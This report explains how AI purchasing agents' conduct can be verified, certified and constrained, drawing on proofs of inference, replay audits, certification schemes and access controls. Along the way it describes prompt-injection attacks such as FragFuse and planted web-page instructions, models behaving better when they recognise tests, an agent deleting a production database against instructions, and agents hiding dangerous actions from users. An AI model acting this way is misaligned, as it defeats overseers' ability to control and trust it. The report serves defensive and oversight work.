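The models these systems can handle have grown quickly. In the table below, the figures for zkGPT and Sable come from Solberg. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured DeepProve, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM. FlashProve is Anthropic's system, and *Maverick* (2026) gives its time for a single request.

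| System | Model (parameters) | Computation proved | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 (0.1 billion) | One run | About 22 s, CPU | – |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large (0.8 billion) | 16 tokens of context | 526 s, 32 CPU threads | – |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B (7 billion) | One run | 388 s | 2.4 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B (32 billion) | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s, one GPU | 19 s |
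| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (401 billion) | One token after a 1,024-token prompt | 58.8 s, one GPU | About 21 s |

The rows can't be compared directly, because the hardware and the claims differ. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including the random choices between words and the decision to stop. By default, FlashProve checks only one token, the one the model ranks highest. Solberg reports that it handles about 111 tokens a second when it processes 24 prompts together, or one 1,024-token prompt roughly every nine seconds. At that rate, proving a 200-token reply one token at a time would take about half an hour. FlashProve can check every token of a stored reply at once, but only against a looser standard. The model FlashProve checks also uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token, because it activates different parts for different words.

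Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a reply as to compute it, but Solberg estimates that the proof costs only 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. If the purchasing agent made 20 such requests while negotiating a $240 flour order, the proofs would cost about $1.28. However, the merchant would have to wait for them and download about 141 MB for each. It would be more practical to store the records and produce proofs only when someone disputes a deal.

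A less obvious drawback of Sable is reduced accuracy. Ordinary hardware rounds its calculations, and the results can vary slightly with the order in which it adds numbers or the other requests it is handling. One changed token can alter everything after it. Sable therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and always gives the same result, and the provider must serve customers this version. On a standard collection of text, this version chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

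Sable's proofs also reveal some information about the computation. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a private model's weights, so Sable is suited to open-weight models. FlashProve produces zero-knowledge proofs, which keep the weights hidden. But if the weights are secret, the merchant learns only that the provider used the weights it had committed to. Someone else has to confirm which model those weights belong to and whether it is any good.

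Some checks require less computation but provide weaker assurance. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a scheme in which the server commits to its intermediate results in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals the values along a path through the network, which the client checks in 12.44 milliseconds. The scheme is fast because it examines only a small part of the computation, which also makes the evidence weaker. *Maverick* lets a client check the server's multiplications while a reply is arriving, with no extra work for the server. The client stores 3.3 GB of data for a model whose weights take about 400 GB.

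*Maverick* serves a model provider's customer, here the software firm. It could assure the firm that the provider hadn't switched models. The merchant takes no part in that exchange and would still be relying on the firm.

### Binding Agent ID

*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies proofs to the agent's own program and to the person using it. Its design, BAID, combines hashes of the program and its configuration with the user's identifier and a name to form one agent identifier, which it records on a blockchain. An attacker who steals the agent's private key still can't produce a valid proof for a different program.

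A session begins with a proof that the operator's face matches a stored template. BAID then proves that the agent's configuration matches the hash on the blockchain. For each turn of the conversation, it proves that the program handled the model's reply correctly, ran the right tool and updated its memory. Every proof also verifies the one before it, so nobody can drop or reorder a turn. If the purchasing agent had to get approval before paying, an attacker couldn't remove the approval step from the record.

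On an Apple M1 computer, each proof took between 15 and 40 seconds to make, although the program steps took less than 20 milliseconds. Proving a three-turn session took about 2 minutes and 42 seconds. Checking took much less time, rising from 14 milliseconds for the first proof to 93 for the last. According to the paper's appendix, proofs stay the same size, but the measured ones grew by about 250 KB with every turn. At that rate, a 100-turn conversation would end with a proof of about 25 MB.

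The language model in BAID is a remote service, and BAID uses a technique called zkTLS to show that a reply came from a particular server over a secure connection. The proof can link a reply to OpenAI's server, for example, but it doesn't show which model produced the reply or prove the model's computation. Zhou describes BAID as proving a model's entire computation in about 120 seconds, which doesn't match the design or the timings in Lin and colleagues' paper on BAID.

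Even the link to the server is weaker than it looks, because in an ordinary secure connection both ends share the key that authenticates the data. A dishonest client could use that key to authenticate a false reply. Other zkTLS designs deal with this by having a third party watch the connection or hold part of the key. Lin and colleagues claim that an attacker can't substitute a false reply, but they describe no such third party.

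The face check has a similar gap because its proof covers only the comparison between two lists of 128 numbers, one from the camera and one from the stored template. Someone who controlled the computer and had the template could submit it in place of the camera's list. BAID is strongest at showing that a registered program processed certain inputs in a certain order, but the merchant still needs another reason to believe the inputs were real.

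### Replaying recorded interactions

An auditor can also check whether the declared model produced a recorded reply by running the model again with the same input and settings and comparing the two replies. This check, called replay, needs no special hardware and works for a model of any size, as long as the auditor can still access it. Replaying every interaction would double the computation required, but replaying a sample of 300 of the purchasing agent's 10,000 messages from the past year would add only about 3%.

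A small sample can say a good deal. Suppose the firm has secretly replaced the declared model, and the replacement's replies fail the comparison in a share ε of interactions. It passes one randomly chosen check with probability 1 − ε, and it passes n independent checks with probability

(1 − ε)ⁿ

The auditor chooses a significance level α and, after n passes, rules out any value of ε that would have made this result less likely than α. The values that remain satisfy (1 − ε)ⁿ ≥ α. Taking the nth root of both sides and rearranging gives

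ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)

With n = 300 and α = 0.05, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. This means that a replacement diverging in more than about 1% of interactions would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 300 checks, not that there is a 95% chance that the model is genuine. For small ε, the number of checks needed is roughly ln(1/α)/ε, so halving the limit takes twice as many checks.

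For the purchasing agent, 1% of 10,000 messages is 100 messages. A dishonest firm could save those for its largest orders, because the bound counts interactions regardless of the money involved. An auditor could therefore check every order above a certain value and sample the rest.

The bound also depends on several assumptions:

- The auditor picks the checks at random from the interactions that matter, and the firm doesn't know in advance which ones they will be. A fixed set of test questions would let the firm use the declared model for the tests and another for real customers.
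- The recorded inputs are genuine. Zhou has the sender and the receiver both sign a hash of each message, so an agent can't later invent a different message from the merchant.
- The auditor can run the same version of the model with the same settings, which becomes impossible if the provider has withdrawn it.
- The comparison reliably separates the declared model from any other.

The last assumption is the most problematic, because a model given the same input twice may produce different text. Zhou tested this on nine models from seven providers, using 100 prompts across six kinds of task. The models ran at temperature zero, which makes a model choose its most likely next token and should remove deliberate randomness. The paper describes ten runs of each prompt, which would make 9,000 calls, but reports 5,400, so the exact procedure is unclear. Zhou compared 15,120 pairs of replies.

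The main measure, CharMatch, is the share of positions at which two replies have the same character. Replies from the same model averaged 0.538, and replies from different models averaged 0.114. The averages for single models ranged from 0.169 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5. None of the three models that reason at length before answering, out of nine tested, scored above about 0.4. Most of the models date from 2025, and newer ones may be more or less consistent.

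CharMatch can give a low score to messages that mean nearly the same thing. "We can offer $170" has one more letter at the start than "I can offer $170", which shifts everything after it, so few characters line up. An important change can also go unflagged. Zhou's best threshold for telling models apart was 0.146, and a long message with one price changed from $170 to $270 would easily pass it. The bound on ε would not cover that change, because it covers only the differences that the comparison flags.

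The study's error rates also cast doubt on a test that demands 300 passes in a row. Zhou compared four measures of similarity, using the best threshold for each. Even for the best measure, the false-alarm rate (genuine pairs flagged) and the miss rate (mismatched pairs passed) add up to about 41%. If the false-alarm rate were only 1%, an honest agent would still pass all 300 checks with a probability of just 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the auditor would wrongly accuse about 19 in 20 honest firms. Allowing three failures in 300 would reduce false accusations but raise the limit on ε from 1% to about 2.6%.

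Replay works much better when the auditor controls the conditions. Zhou cites earlier work in which replay with fixed settings reproduced more than 98% of tokens, and another system that reproduced every bit on the same type of chip. A firm that wants auditors to check its agent should therefore choose a consistent model and record the hardware, software and settings it used. The purchasing agent could also put its prices and promises in a fixed format so auditors can compare the numbers directly.

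Zhou also tested replay against simulated attacks by training hidden harmful behaviours into three open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. With only ten checks, replay detected about 99% of the altered models, because the training had also changed their ordinary replies. This is encouraging, but Zhou did not try to keep those replies the same, and acknowledges that more careful methods might be harder to detect.

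An agent that nobody can check also weakens the evidence for every agent that uses its work. Suppose the purchasing agent's sub-agent invents a low price from a rival mill and leaves nothing for an auditor to replay. The purchasing agent uses that price exactly as received, so an auditor who replays its negotiation can get a perfect match even though the merchant was misled.

### Correct software, bad conduct

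An agent can pass all of these checks and still break its declared principles. A TEE can confirm that a rule is in the agent's prompt, but not that the model will follow it. A planted instruction on a mill's web page doesn't change the measurement, because the agent reads the page after the processor has measured its software. Replay wouldn't catch the attack either. If the auditor feeds the same page to the same model, it may well place the same unwanted order, and the two orders will match.

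Many agents also find and connect to new tools after the measurement, without any change to their program. Zhou points out that both a TEE report and BAID's program hash can miss this, so the capability-bound certificate has the verifier check the tool list again at each request. The firm could instead write a fixed list of tools into the measured program and have it refuse any others, but tools that run on other companies' servers could still change.

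A report also covers only the software it describes. The firm could run an attested agent for inspection and send its real messages from another program. The merchant can prevent this by accepting only messages signed with the key in the report. Even then, someone at the firm could telephone the merchant and lie about a cheaper supplier.

Attestation is most useful when the measured program enforces a rule itself instead of passing the rule to a model as text. Suppose the program blocks any message that mentions a competing offer unless a dated copy is on file. An auditor can read that code once and publish its measurement. The merchant can then confirm before each negotiation that the check is in place, without seeing the rival's prices. The merchant must still trust that the copy is genuine, because the program can confirm that a file exists and has a date but can't detect whether someone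 at the firm fabricated it.

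## Certification: who vouches for an agent's conduct

The flour merchant most wants to know how the purchasing agent behaves, such as whether it passes on customers' details or invents competing offers. A signature shows only who made a claim, and a hardware report shows only which program is running. In certification, a third party, the certifier, tests or audits the agent and vouches that it has a stated property. The merchant then depends on how carefully the certifier worked, though the firm under test usually pays the certifier.

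### Testing one claim

Suppose the software firm wants a certificate that its agent does not disclose customer data. That claim is too vague to test because it doesn't specify what counts as disclosure. The agent may have to give a courier a customer's address to get a wedding cake delivered, and a mill can infer something about the bakery's customers from an order for 40 kilograms of gluten-free flour. The certifier could narrow the claim to "the agent does not send a customer's name, address, phone number or order to any seller". This version doesn't cover what the agent tells couriers or what sellers infer from its orders, but readers can see those limits from the wording.

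The certifier then chooses the test conditions. It runs the agent with its real model, prompt, tools and permissions in a copy of the bakery's systems, filled with invented customers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, working draft, September 2026) recommends a mix of routine tasks, cases at the edge of the agent's job, tool failures, conflicting instructions and commands hidden in outside material. To test this claim, some of the simulated sellers should ask for a customer's address and give a plausible reason, such as direct delivery. The certifier repeats each scenario because a model may respond differently to the same task.

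If the agent discloses nothing in 300 independent runs, the certifier can rule out rates above about 1%, by the same reasoning as for replayed messages. Repeating ten scenarios 30 times each doesn't count as 300 independent runs, because it gives good evidence about those ten scenarios but little about others. The certificate also has to specify the unit for the rate, such as messages or orders. If an agent discloses data in 1% of its messages and a typical order takes 20 messages, about 18% of orders will involve a disclosure.

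In a failure rate, one leaked surname counts the same as a leaked customer list. Hsu and colleagues therefore set "floors", conditions the agent must meet regardless of its average performance. Leaking the whole list even once could block the certificate.

The certificate also needs an expiry date and a list of changes that void it. In the draft's two worked examples, the claim lasts one month or until a material change to the model, tools or safeguards, whichever comes first. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies agents, gives a longer list in its *Response to Consultation* for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. That list includes changes to prompts, data sources, memory, approval thresholds and the customers an agent serves, as well as new threats from outside. If the operator can show that a change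 affects only some of the tests, AIUC prefers to repeat only those. If the software firm gave its agent a web browser, the certifier would have to repeat at least the tests with planted instructions. Zhou's capability-bound certificate could enforce this part of the list automatically, because it stops working when the tools change.

### Claims a certifier can support

The evidence available to a certifier depends on the type of claim.

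| Claim about the purchasing agent | Possible evidence | What the certifier can honestly state |
|---|---|---|
| The payment service refuses orders above $200 without a recorded approval | Inspection of the settings, and attempts to place such orders | True of this configuration on this date |
| The agent rarely sends customer data to sellers | Repeated runs | No disclosures in 300 runs under the listed conditions, so a rate below about 1% under those conditions |
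| The agent will always deal honestly with sellers | No set of tests is enough | Nothing, though the operator can promise it and accept the consequences |

Chan and colleagues advise certifiers to attest only to what science can establish about an agent. They doubt anyone can yet give useful bounds on whether an agent will ever break a safety rule.

Facts about configuration give the firmest support, but even these can mislead when a person is part of the safeguard. The payment service may require the owner's approval for every order above $200, but she may tap "approve" within two seconds each time. Hsu and colleagues would look at how long she takes and how often she edits or rejects an order, and would classify the agent as more autonomous if she turned out to be approving orders without checking them. They also suggest that an assessor occasionally insert a wrong order, perhaps for a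 year's supply of yeast, to see whether she notices, with software blocking the order before it takes effect.

### Why test results may not carry over

A certificate for a product doesn't cover every way of setting it up. Hsu and colleagues point out that an agent with read-only access in a test environment poses a different risk from the same product with access to live systems. Agents working together can also do things that none of them can do alone. For example, the bakery's purchasing agent might be able to contact sellers but not read the customer file, while a sub-agent can read the file but not contact sellers. Testing each agent separately will find no leak, but the two can still leak an address if the sub-agent includes it in a note to the purchasing agent.

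A failure rate can understate the risk from hostile inputs, because attackers don't choose their methods at random. Suppose one of the certifier's 100 planted instructions makes the agent reveal an address. The measured failure rate is 1%, but an attacker who finds that instruction can keep using it. A certifier should report such an attack as a weakness rather than only counting it in the failure rate.

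A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave better than usual. The evidence that Baum and colleagues cite suggests that the best models can often tell test transcripts from real use, though less reliably than people can. Suppose an agent discloses data in a share *p* of real tasks, recognises a share *r* of tests and never discloses anything in the tests it recognises. The certifier will then measure a rate of

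(1 − r)p

Suppose an agent violates its declared principles 5% of the time, but recognises 80% of tests and complies in those. The measured violation rate is then 1%, a fifth of the true one. Running more tests makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this bias. Hsu and colleagues still list as an open research question how to protect benchmarks from agents that recognise tests.

The certifier could search the model's written reasoning for signs that it noticed the test, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. AIUC warns that a model's displayed reasoning may differ from the process that produced its action, and recommends treating it as an unverified explanation.

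Testing the agent in real use avoids part of this problem. With the bakery's consent, the certifier could add an invented customer to the live records and give her an email address that appears nowhere else. If a stranger writes to that address, her details have leaked. An agent that can't tell which customer is invented has to protect all of them to pass. The method misses a leak if the seller who receives her details never uses them, and it can't show whether the agent or an employee was responsible.

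### The TRUSTe seal

Website certification is the clearest example of the risks of relying on third parties. From the late 1990s, TRUSTe awarded websites a privacy seal to display to visitors, and its members came to include Microsoft and eBay. In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, endorsed private seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy.

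Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether sites with seals were safer than sites without them. He compared the membership lists of TRUSTe and a competing scheme, BBBOnLine, with safety ratings of about half a million popular sites. The ratings came from SiteAdvisor, whose advisory board he sat on. SiteAdvisor's software entered a different email address in each web form it found and counted the messages each address received. It also used separate virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan them for spyware.

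| | Trustworthy sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained statistically significant when Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and whether its address ended in .com or .org. It also held among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which SiteAdvisor could fault in more ways than simple pages. BBBOnLine's better record wasn't statistically significant, as one would expect with only three bad sites.

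A seal is informative only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

In the table, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew this would have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

Economists call the cause adverse selection, in which an offer appeals most to the people the offerer least wants, as health insurance does to those who expect to fall ill. A seal does little for a well-known shop but a lot for a site that visitors have reason to distrust. The fee of up to $7,999 a year doesn't deter such a site if the seal brings in more than that. Only the certifier's checks can keep the site out, and TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments and users' complaints. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and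 concluded that none required a member to change anything. It had revoked two certifications in ten years.

Edelman suggests that people are slow to learn to ignore a worthless seal, so later members benefit from the good reputation of the first ones. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 had a bad rating from SiteAdvisor, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. He applied recent ratings to old membership lists, so the trend reflects who joined, not whether existing members got worse. The 3.4% covers all members, while the 5.4% covers only those among the popular sites, so the size of the gap depends partly on which sites one compares.

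TRUSTe's rules also covered less than SiteAdvisor's tests. In 2006 they set no limit on how many emails a site could send or what software it could offer. An email address given to one certified site, Maxmoolah.com, received 485 messages a week, but the site's privacy policy allowed it to share addresses. The site's seal may have been valid under TRUSTe's rules and still have misled visitors who took it as a sign of decent business. Other failures did involve privacy. TRUSTe investigated Gratis Internet in 2004 and cleared it, but a later lawsuit by New York's attorney general revealed that Gratis had sold data on 7.2 million users after promising not to.

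TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early draft of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed on average and that every certified site had to change something first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman, because rejecting the worst 12% of applicants doesn't make the rest better than sites that never applied.

Later evidence suggests that TRUSTe never carried out many of its checks. A 2014 study by Connolly and others, cited by Chan and colleagues, found that TRUSTe often did nothing to verify the privacy policies it claimed to have verified. In the same year, TRUSTe settled FTC charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it advertised.

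BBBOnLine did better by evaluating applicants in detail, but this made it slow. It reported only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applications and later closed its privacy programme to new applicants. A careful certifier of agents would face the same problem with far more applicants, whose products change every month.

### Reliability profiles in finance

Hsu and colleagues want banks to describe their agents in a common format, the Agent Reliability Profile. The lead author is a former head of the US agency that supervises national banks, and the non-profit MLCommons sponsors the work. A profile claims that one deployed agent is reliable within a boundary that has four parts. With a different list of settings, the format could also describe the purchasing agent:

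| Part of the boundary | What it describes | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy tier | How much the agent does alone, from T0 (suggestions only) to T4 (acts without approval inside limits enforced by software) | T3: completes orders, and asks for help above $200 |
| Operational design domain | The setting in which the agent is meant to work | Buying ingredients for one bakery |
| Action classes | Permitted and prohibited actions, chosen from 12 classes | May read price lists, write to sellers and pay; may not change access permissions |
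| Control envelope | The safeguards around the agent | Spending cap, filter on outgoing messages, log of every action |

The boundary makes it possible to prove the claim wrong. If the agent's account can change permissions, the claim about actions is false even if the agent has never changed any. If the bakery starts using the agent to buy ovens, the profile no longer applies.

Profiles come in three levels. Level 1 is a declaration that the operator compiles from its own documents and settings, without any testing. For Level 2, the operator tests the agent itself. Level 3, the only level that is certification in the usual sense, requires a qualified independent assessor to run the tests. The four parts of the boundary can have different levels, but the overall level is the lowest of them, so a firm can't use an independent test of its spending cap to make the whole profile look verified.

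Banks have too many agents to test one by one. BNY reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on its internal platform. For such cases, the draft proposes a profile for the platform, which sets a limit on what any agent built there can do. Each agent's own profile refers to the platform's profile. This saves much testing, but if a single agent exceeds the limit, the platform's profile and every profile that depends on it become void.

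The proposal deals well with vague claims and outdated certificates but is weaker against adverse selection, because it doesn't specify who would qualify as an independent assessor or which conflicts of interest would disqualify one. The next steps are to agree on the vocabulary and compile profiles for real agents, so there is no evidence yet on whether a good profile predicts good conduct.

### AIUC-1

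The company AIUC already issues certificates for agents. It launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a plan to combine insurance, audits and certification, according to Fortune (2025). Its standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls in areas such as security, reliability and privacy, according to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. AIUC tests the agent's behaviour, and an accredited audit firm reviews the operator's policies and records. Audits are annual, and AIUC repeats its tests every quarter in between. Schellman was the first accredited firm, and BSI offers a similar audit, described in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Certification under the better-known standard ISO 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI and doesn't involve testing any particular agent.

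AIUC gives the example of an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. The operator shows that it has restricted the agent's tools, limited its transactions and logged each tool call. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. The buyer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The evidence on customer data is more mixed. The standard requires safeguards against leaks of personal data through an agent's outputs and logs, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. Every 12 months, operators must also meet a requirement to prevent one customer's data from being exposed to another, which matters to a firm that serves several bakeries. An unofficial copy of the standard, myctrl.tools' *Prevent cross-customer data exposure*, lists three controls for this requirement. One concerns consent to combining data, which operators typically demonstrate with their terms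 of service or a data processing agreement, so that part of the evidence is another declaration.

Zeltser is mainly concerned about the incentives. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the operator decides which agent, tools and data the audit covers. The operator also chooses the auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became inflated.

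AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money on a bad agent they had certified. This argument is stronger if AIUC pays claims from its own funds. If another insurer backs its policies, that insurer would bear most of the direct loss, and AIUC would risk mainly its reputation and future sales.

None of this shows that AIUC's tests are lax, and TRUSTe had nothing comparable to AIUC's quarterly testing. Zeltser advises buyers to treat the report as useful evidence, check which agent, model versions and tools it covers, and ask for the latest quarterly results.

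### Checking the certifiers

Edelman proposes making certifiers liable when they fail to take reasonable care. The website certifier TRUSTe earned a fee only for sites it approved, and its terms forbade users to rely on its certifications. Liability would give certifiers a financial reason to refuse doubtful firms. Suppose a certifier charges $8,000 and estimates a one-in-twenty chance that a firm will cause a loss for which a court would make the certifier pay $500,000. The expected cost of approving the firm is $25,000, which is more than the fee. Certifiers would probably charge more and turn away small firms with no track record, including some honest ones.

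An outside body could also audit the certifiers by repeating Edelman's study. It would test a random sample of certified agents and a similar sample of uncertified ones, then publish the results for each certifier. Without the uncertified sample, a 5% failure rate among certified agents might seem tolerable even if uncertified agents failed half as often.

Certifiers can make such checks easier by publishing their methods, the number of runs and every failure. Edelman also proposes that regulators publish complaints about certified sites. But certifiers can't publish the exact test scenarios while they are in use, because operators could prepare their agents for them. Hsu and colleagues propose a benchmark with a hidden set of scenarios that changes over time. A certifier could release each set after retiring it, so outsiders could judge whether the tests were hard enough.

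California has begun to regulate AI auditors. Its bill AB 1405, now titled "Artificial intelligence: auditors: registration", became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An early version would have required auditors of AI systems to enrol with the state's Government Operations Agency and meet minimum standards when they carried out audits under state law, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, a machine-generated summary of a March 2026 version, also lists a ban on conflicts of interest, limits on disclosing information and a system for reporting misconduct. Legislators later changed at least the bill's title, so the final duties may differ.

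A ban on conflicts of interest would address the weakness that TRUSTe and the credit-rating agencies shared, if it covered the certifier's other business with the firm it was judging. But if the law covers only audits that other state laws require, it may not apply to a certificate that the software firm buys voluntarily to reassure sellers.

The audits in Illinois' SB 315 cover AI developers, not individual agents. An audit of the company that made the purchasing agent's model could be valuable for other reasons, but the flour merchant would learn little about this agent from it, because the software firm wrote the prompt, chose the tools and decided which customer records the agent can read.

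## Access controls: turning principles into enforced rules

An access control can stop the purchasing agent from exceeding its spending limit, whereas an audit can only show afterward whether it did. When the model proposes an action, an ordinary program between the model and its tools allows or blocks it. Someone must first turn each declared principle into a rule that the program can apply, and the agent's three principles differ greatly in how well they can be written as rules.

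### How the check works

Suppose the model decides to order $240 of flour. It writes a tool call, a structured request that names the payment tool, the seller and the amount. A component called the policy enforcement point intercepts the call before it reaches the tool and sends the details to a policy decision point. The decision point looks up the relevant rules and any facts they depend on, such as whether the owner has approved the order, and returns "allow" or "deny". The owner has not approved this order, so the decision is "deny". The enforcement point discards the call and sends the model the reason. The agent can then request the owner's approval and try again.

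Security engineers used this design long before language models existed. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, recommends it for agents, partly because it keeps the rules separate from the application. The bakery could raise its limit to $250 without rewriting the agent.

The check has to cover fewer actions if the agent starts with few permissions. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the permissions its task requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, applies this principle at several levels. The purchasing agent doesn't need a tool for changing passwords, or the payment tool while it is comparing prices. When it pays, it should be able to pay only known sellers. If it looks up delivery dates, the program can remove customers' names before passing the result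 to the model.

Services can enforce some of these limits themselves by issuing limited-scope tokens. A token's scope is the list of things its holder may do. Many scopes are coarse. For example, one called "email.send" may allow any message to anyone. Rich Authorization Requests, a published extension to OAuth, lets a token describe a particular transaction, such as one payment of up to $200 to one mill. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol also lets an agent start with a narrow token and request a broader one when an operation needs it. Like other credentials, a token that outlasts its task needs to be revoked.

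For some actions, the decision point can refer the question to a person. Surapani and colleagues would require the owner's renewed approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, and use lighter checks for the rest. Applied literally, this would require the bakery's owner to approve even the purchase of one bag of flour, so a $200 threshold is a reasonable compromise. The request should show her the seller, the goods, the amount and whatever prompted the order, and let her approve a smaller order instead, because "Allow this action?" gives her almost nothing to judge.

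The enforcement point also logs each proposed action and decision, including refusals. Agents' own accounts are a poor substitute for this log. Baracaldo cites an experiment in which agents took dangerous actions in 64.7% of runs that met a simulated fault, such as a missing file. In more than half of those cases, the agent never told the user. The log has to be out of the agent's reach, since an attacker who took over the agent could otherwise erase the evidence. People's access to the log also needs to be restricted, because a complete record of the purchasing agent's work would contain the customer details the agent has promised not to share.

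### Translating the three principles

The spending limit translates almost exactly. The decision point only has to compare two numbers, but a limit on single orders lets the agent buy $300 of flour as two orders of $150. To prevent this, the program needs a running total. If *x* is the price of the proposed order and *S* is what the agent has spent without approval in the past 24 hours, the order can go ahead without approval only if

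x + S ≤ 200

After one $150 order, a second would bring the total to $300, so the agent has to ask. Adding up orders over the past 24 hours instead of the calendar day also catches two orders placed on either side of midnight.

The cumulative rule is stricter than the original promise. On a day when the bakery needs $120 of flour and $90 of butter, the owner must approve the second order even though the two are separate purchases. Keeping a separate total for each seller would avoid that, but would let the agent spend $200 at each of ten mills. No formula gets this exactly right, because whether two orders are one purchase depends on why the agent placed them.

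The running total also has to stay correct when several instances buy at once. If two instances each request $150 at the same moment and the program reads *S* as zero both times, both orders will pass. The program therefore has to reserve the first $150 before it considers the second request.

The promise not to share customer data needs a different kind of check, because a filter on outgoing messages would probably miss a mention of the Mill Lane wedding cake. Information-flow control tracks where information came from. When the agent reads the customer file, the program labels the contents as customer data, and anything derived from them gets the same label. The tool for writing to sellers rejects labelled text, so it would block the message about the cake however the agent worded it.

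Such labels are hard to use precisely with language models. Once a model has read the customer file, any sentence it writes could draw on that file, so a program designed to prevent every leak has to label all the model's later output. The agent could then no longer send a mill even a simple greeting.

Developers can reduce this problem by dividing the work. One model could read the customer file and return only how many kilograms of flour the bakery needs, while a second model that never sees the file writes to the mill. Someone still has to decide whether the label can be removed from that number, and the mill may infer something from it. The method also misses information that enters by another route. If the owner mentions a customer's name in her instructions, the program may not label it as customer data.

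Labels can also protect the agent from hostile text. Surapani and colleagues describe a system called CaMeL, which works out the steps of a task from the user's request alone and runs them in its own interpreter. An instruction planted on a mill's web page can't change those steps, even if the model is susceptible to it.

There is no exact test for honest dealing, and a program that requires dated copies of competing offers checks only part of it. To check the rest, the software firm could have a second language model read each outgoing message alongside the agent's records and block messages that seem dishonest.

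Such a judge will make mistakes. Suppose 10 of the agent's 1,000 messages are dishonest, and the judge catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the honest ones. It will stop 9 dishonest messages and about 50 honest ones, so about 85% of the messages it stops will be honest. It also can't detect a lie that the records don't contradict, such as a claim that the owner is about to switch to another mill.

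Attackers can target the judge as well. Baracaldo reports on FragFuse, an attack that splits a forbidden instruction into pieces and hides them among harmless text in an agent's long-term memory. The attack defeated three guard systems that relied on language models.

### Matching the enforcement to the rule

Baracaldo classifies rules by how precise they are, from strict to fuzzy, and enforcement by how dependable it is. Hard enforcement is deterministic, so the same request in the same circumstances always gets the same answer. Soft enforcement relies on a model and may fail. The spending limit is a strict rule, so it suits hard enforcement. The rule of honest dealing is too fuzzy for that, so soft enforcement is the best available.

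The framework is mainly meant to prevent soft enforcement of strict rules. Baracaldo calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement, because the operator writes the rule in a prompt and hopes the model complies. One coding agent deleted a company's production database despite clear instructions not to change anything. The operator could have prevented this by withholding permission to delete the database, however the agent interpreted its instructions.

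Prompts can still be useful. In the experiment with restricted office files, a detailed prompt prevented forbidden transfers as well as the best guard. But an operator can't know in advance that its own prompt will work as well, and an attacker may be able to try repeatedly. If a planted instruction succeeds 2% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Baracaldo accepts prompts as guidance and objects only to treating them as enforcement. It is sensible to state the spending limit in the prompt, so that the agent rarely proposes a forbidden order, and to have the payment service refuse any that it does propose.

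Hard enforcement can also give false confidence if the rule captures the principle poorly. A program can enforce a list of banned words perfectly, but a hateful message may contain none of them. Baracaldo would combine the list with a model trained to recognise hate speech. The same approach suits honest dealing, with an exact check for dated copies and a fallible model to judge everything else. That model should be different from the agent's, since whatever misleads the agent may also mislead another copy of it.

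### Where to put the check

Enforcement points can go in at least six places, each with a different view of the agent's work. The table follows Surapani and colleagues.

| Location | What the check can see | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | The proposed tool and the details of the call | Calls that reach a tool by another route |
| In the software that coordinates the agent | The task, earlier steps and sub-agents | Activity outside that software |
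| Around each tool | Details such as the amount and the recipient | Side effects hidden inside the tool |
| At a gateway in front of a service | The token and the requested operation | The task, and whether a stranger's text prompted the call |
| Around the whole program (a sandbox) | Files, network connections and processes | Whether an email or payment suits the task |
| Inside the service | The account and the requested operation | The people and agents behind the account |

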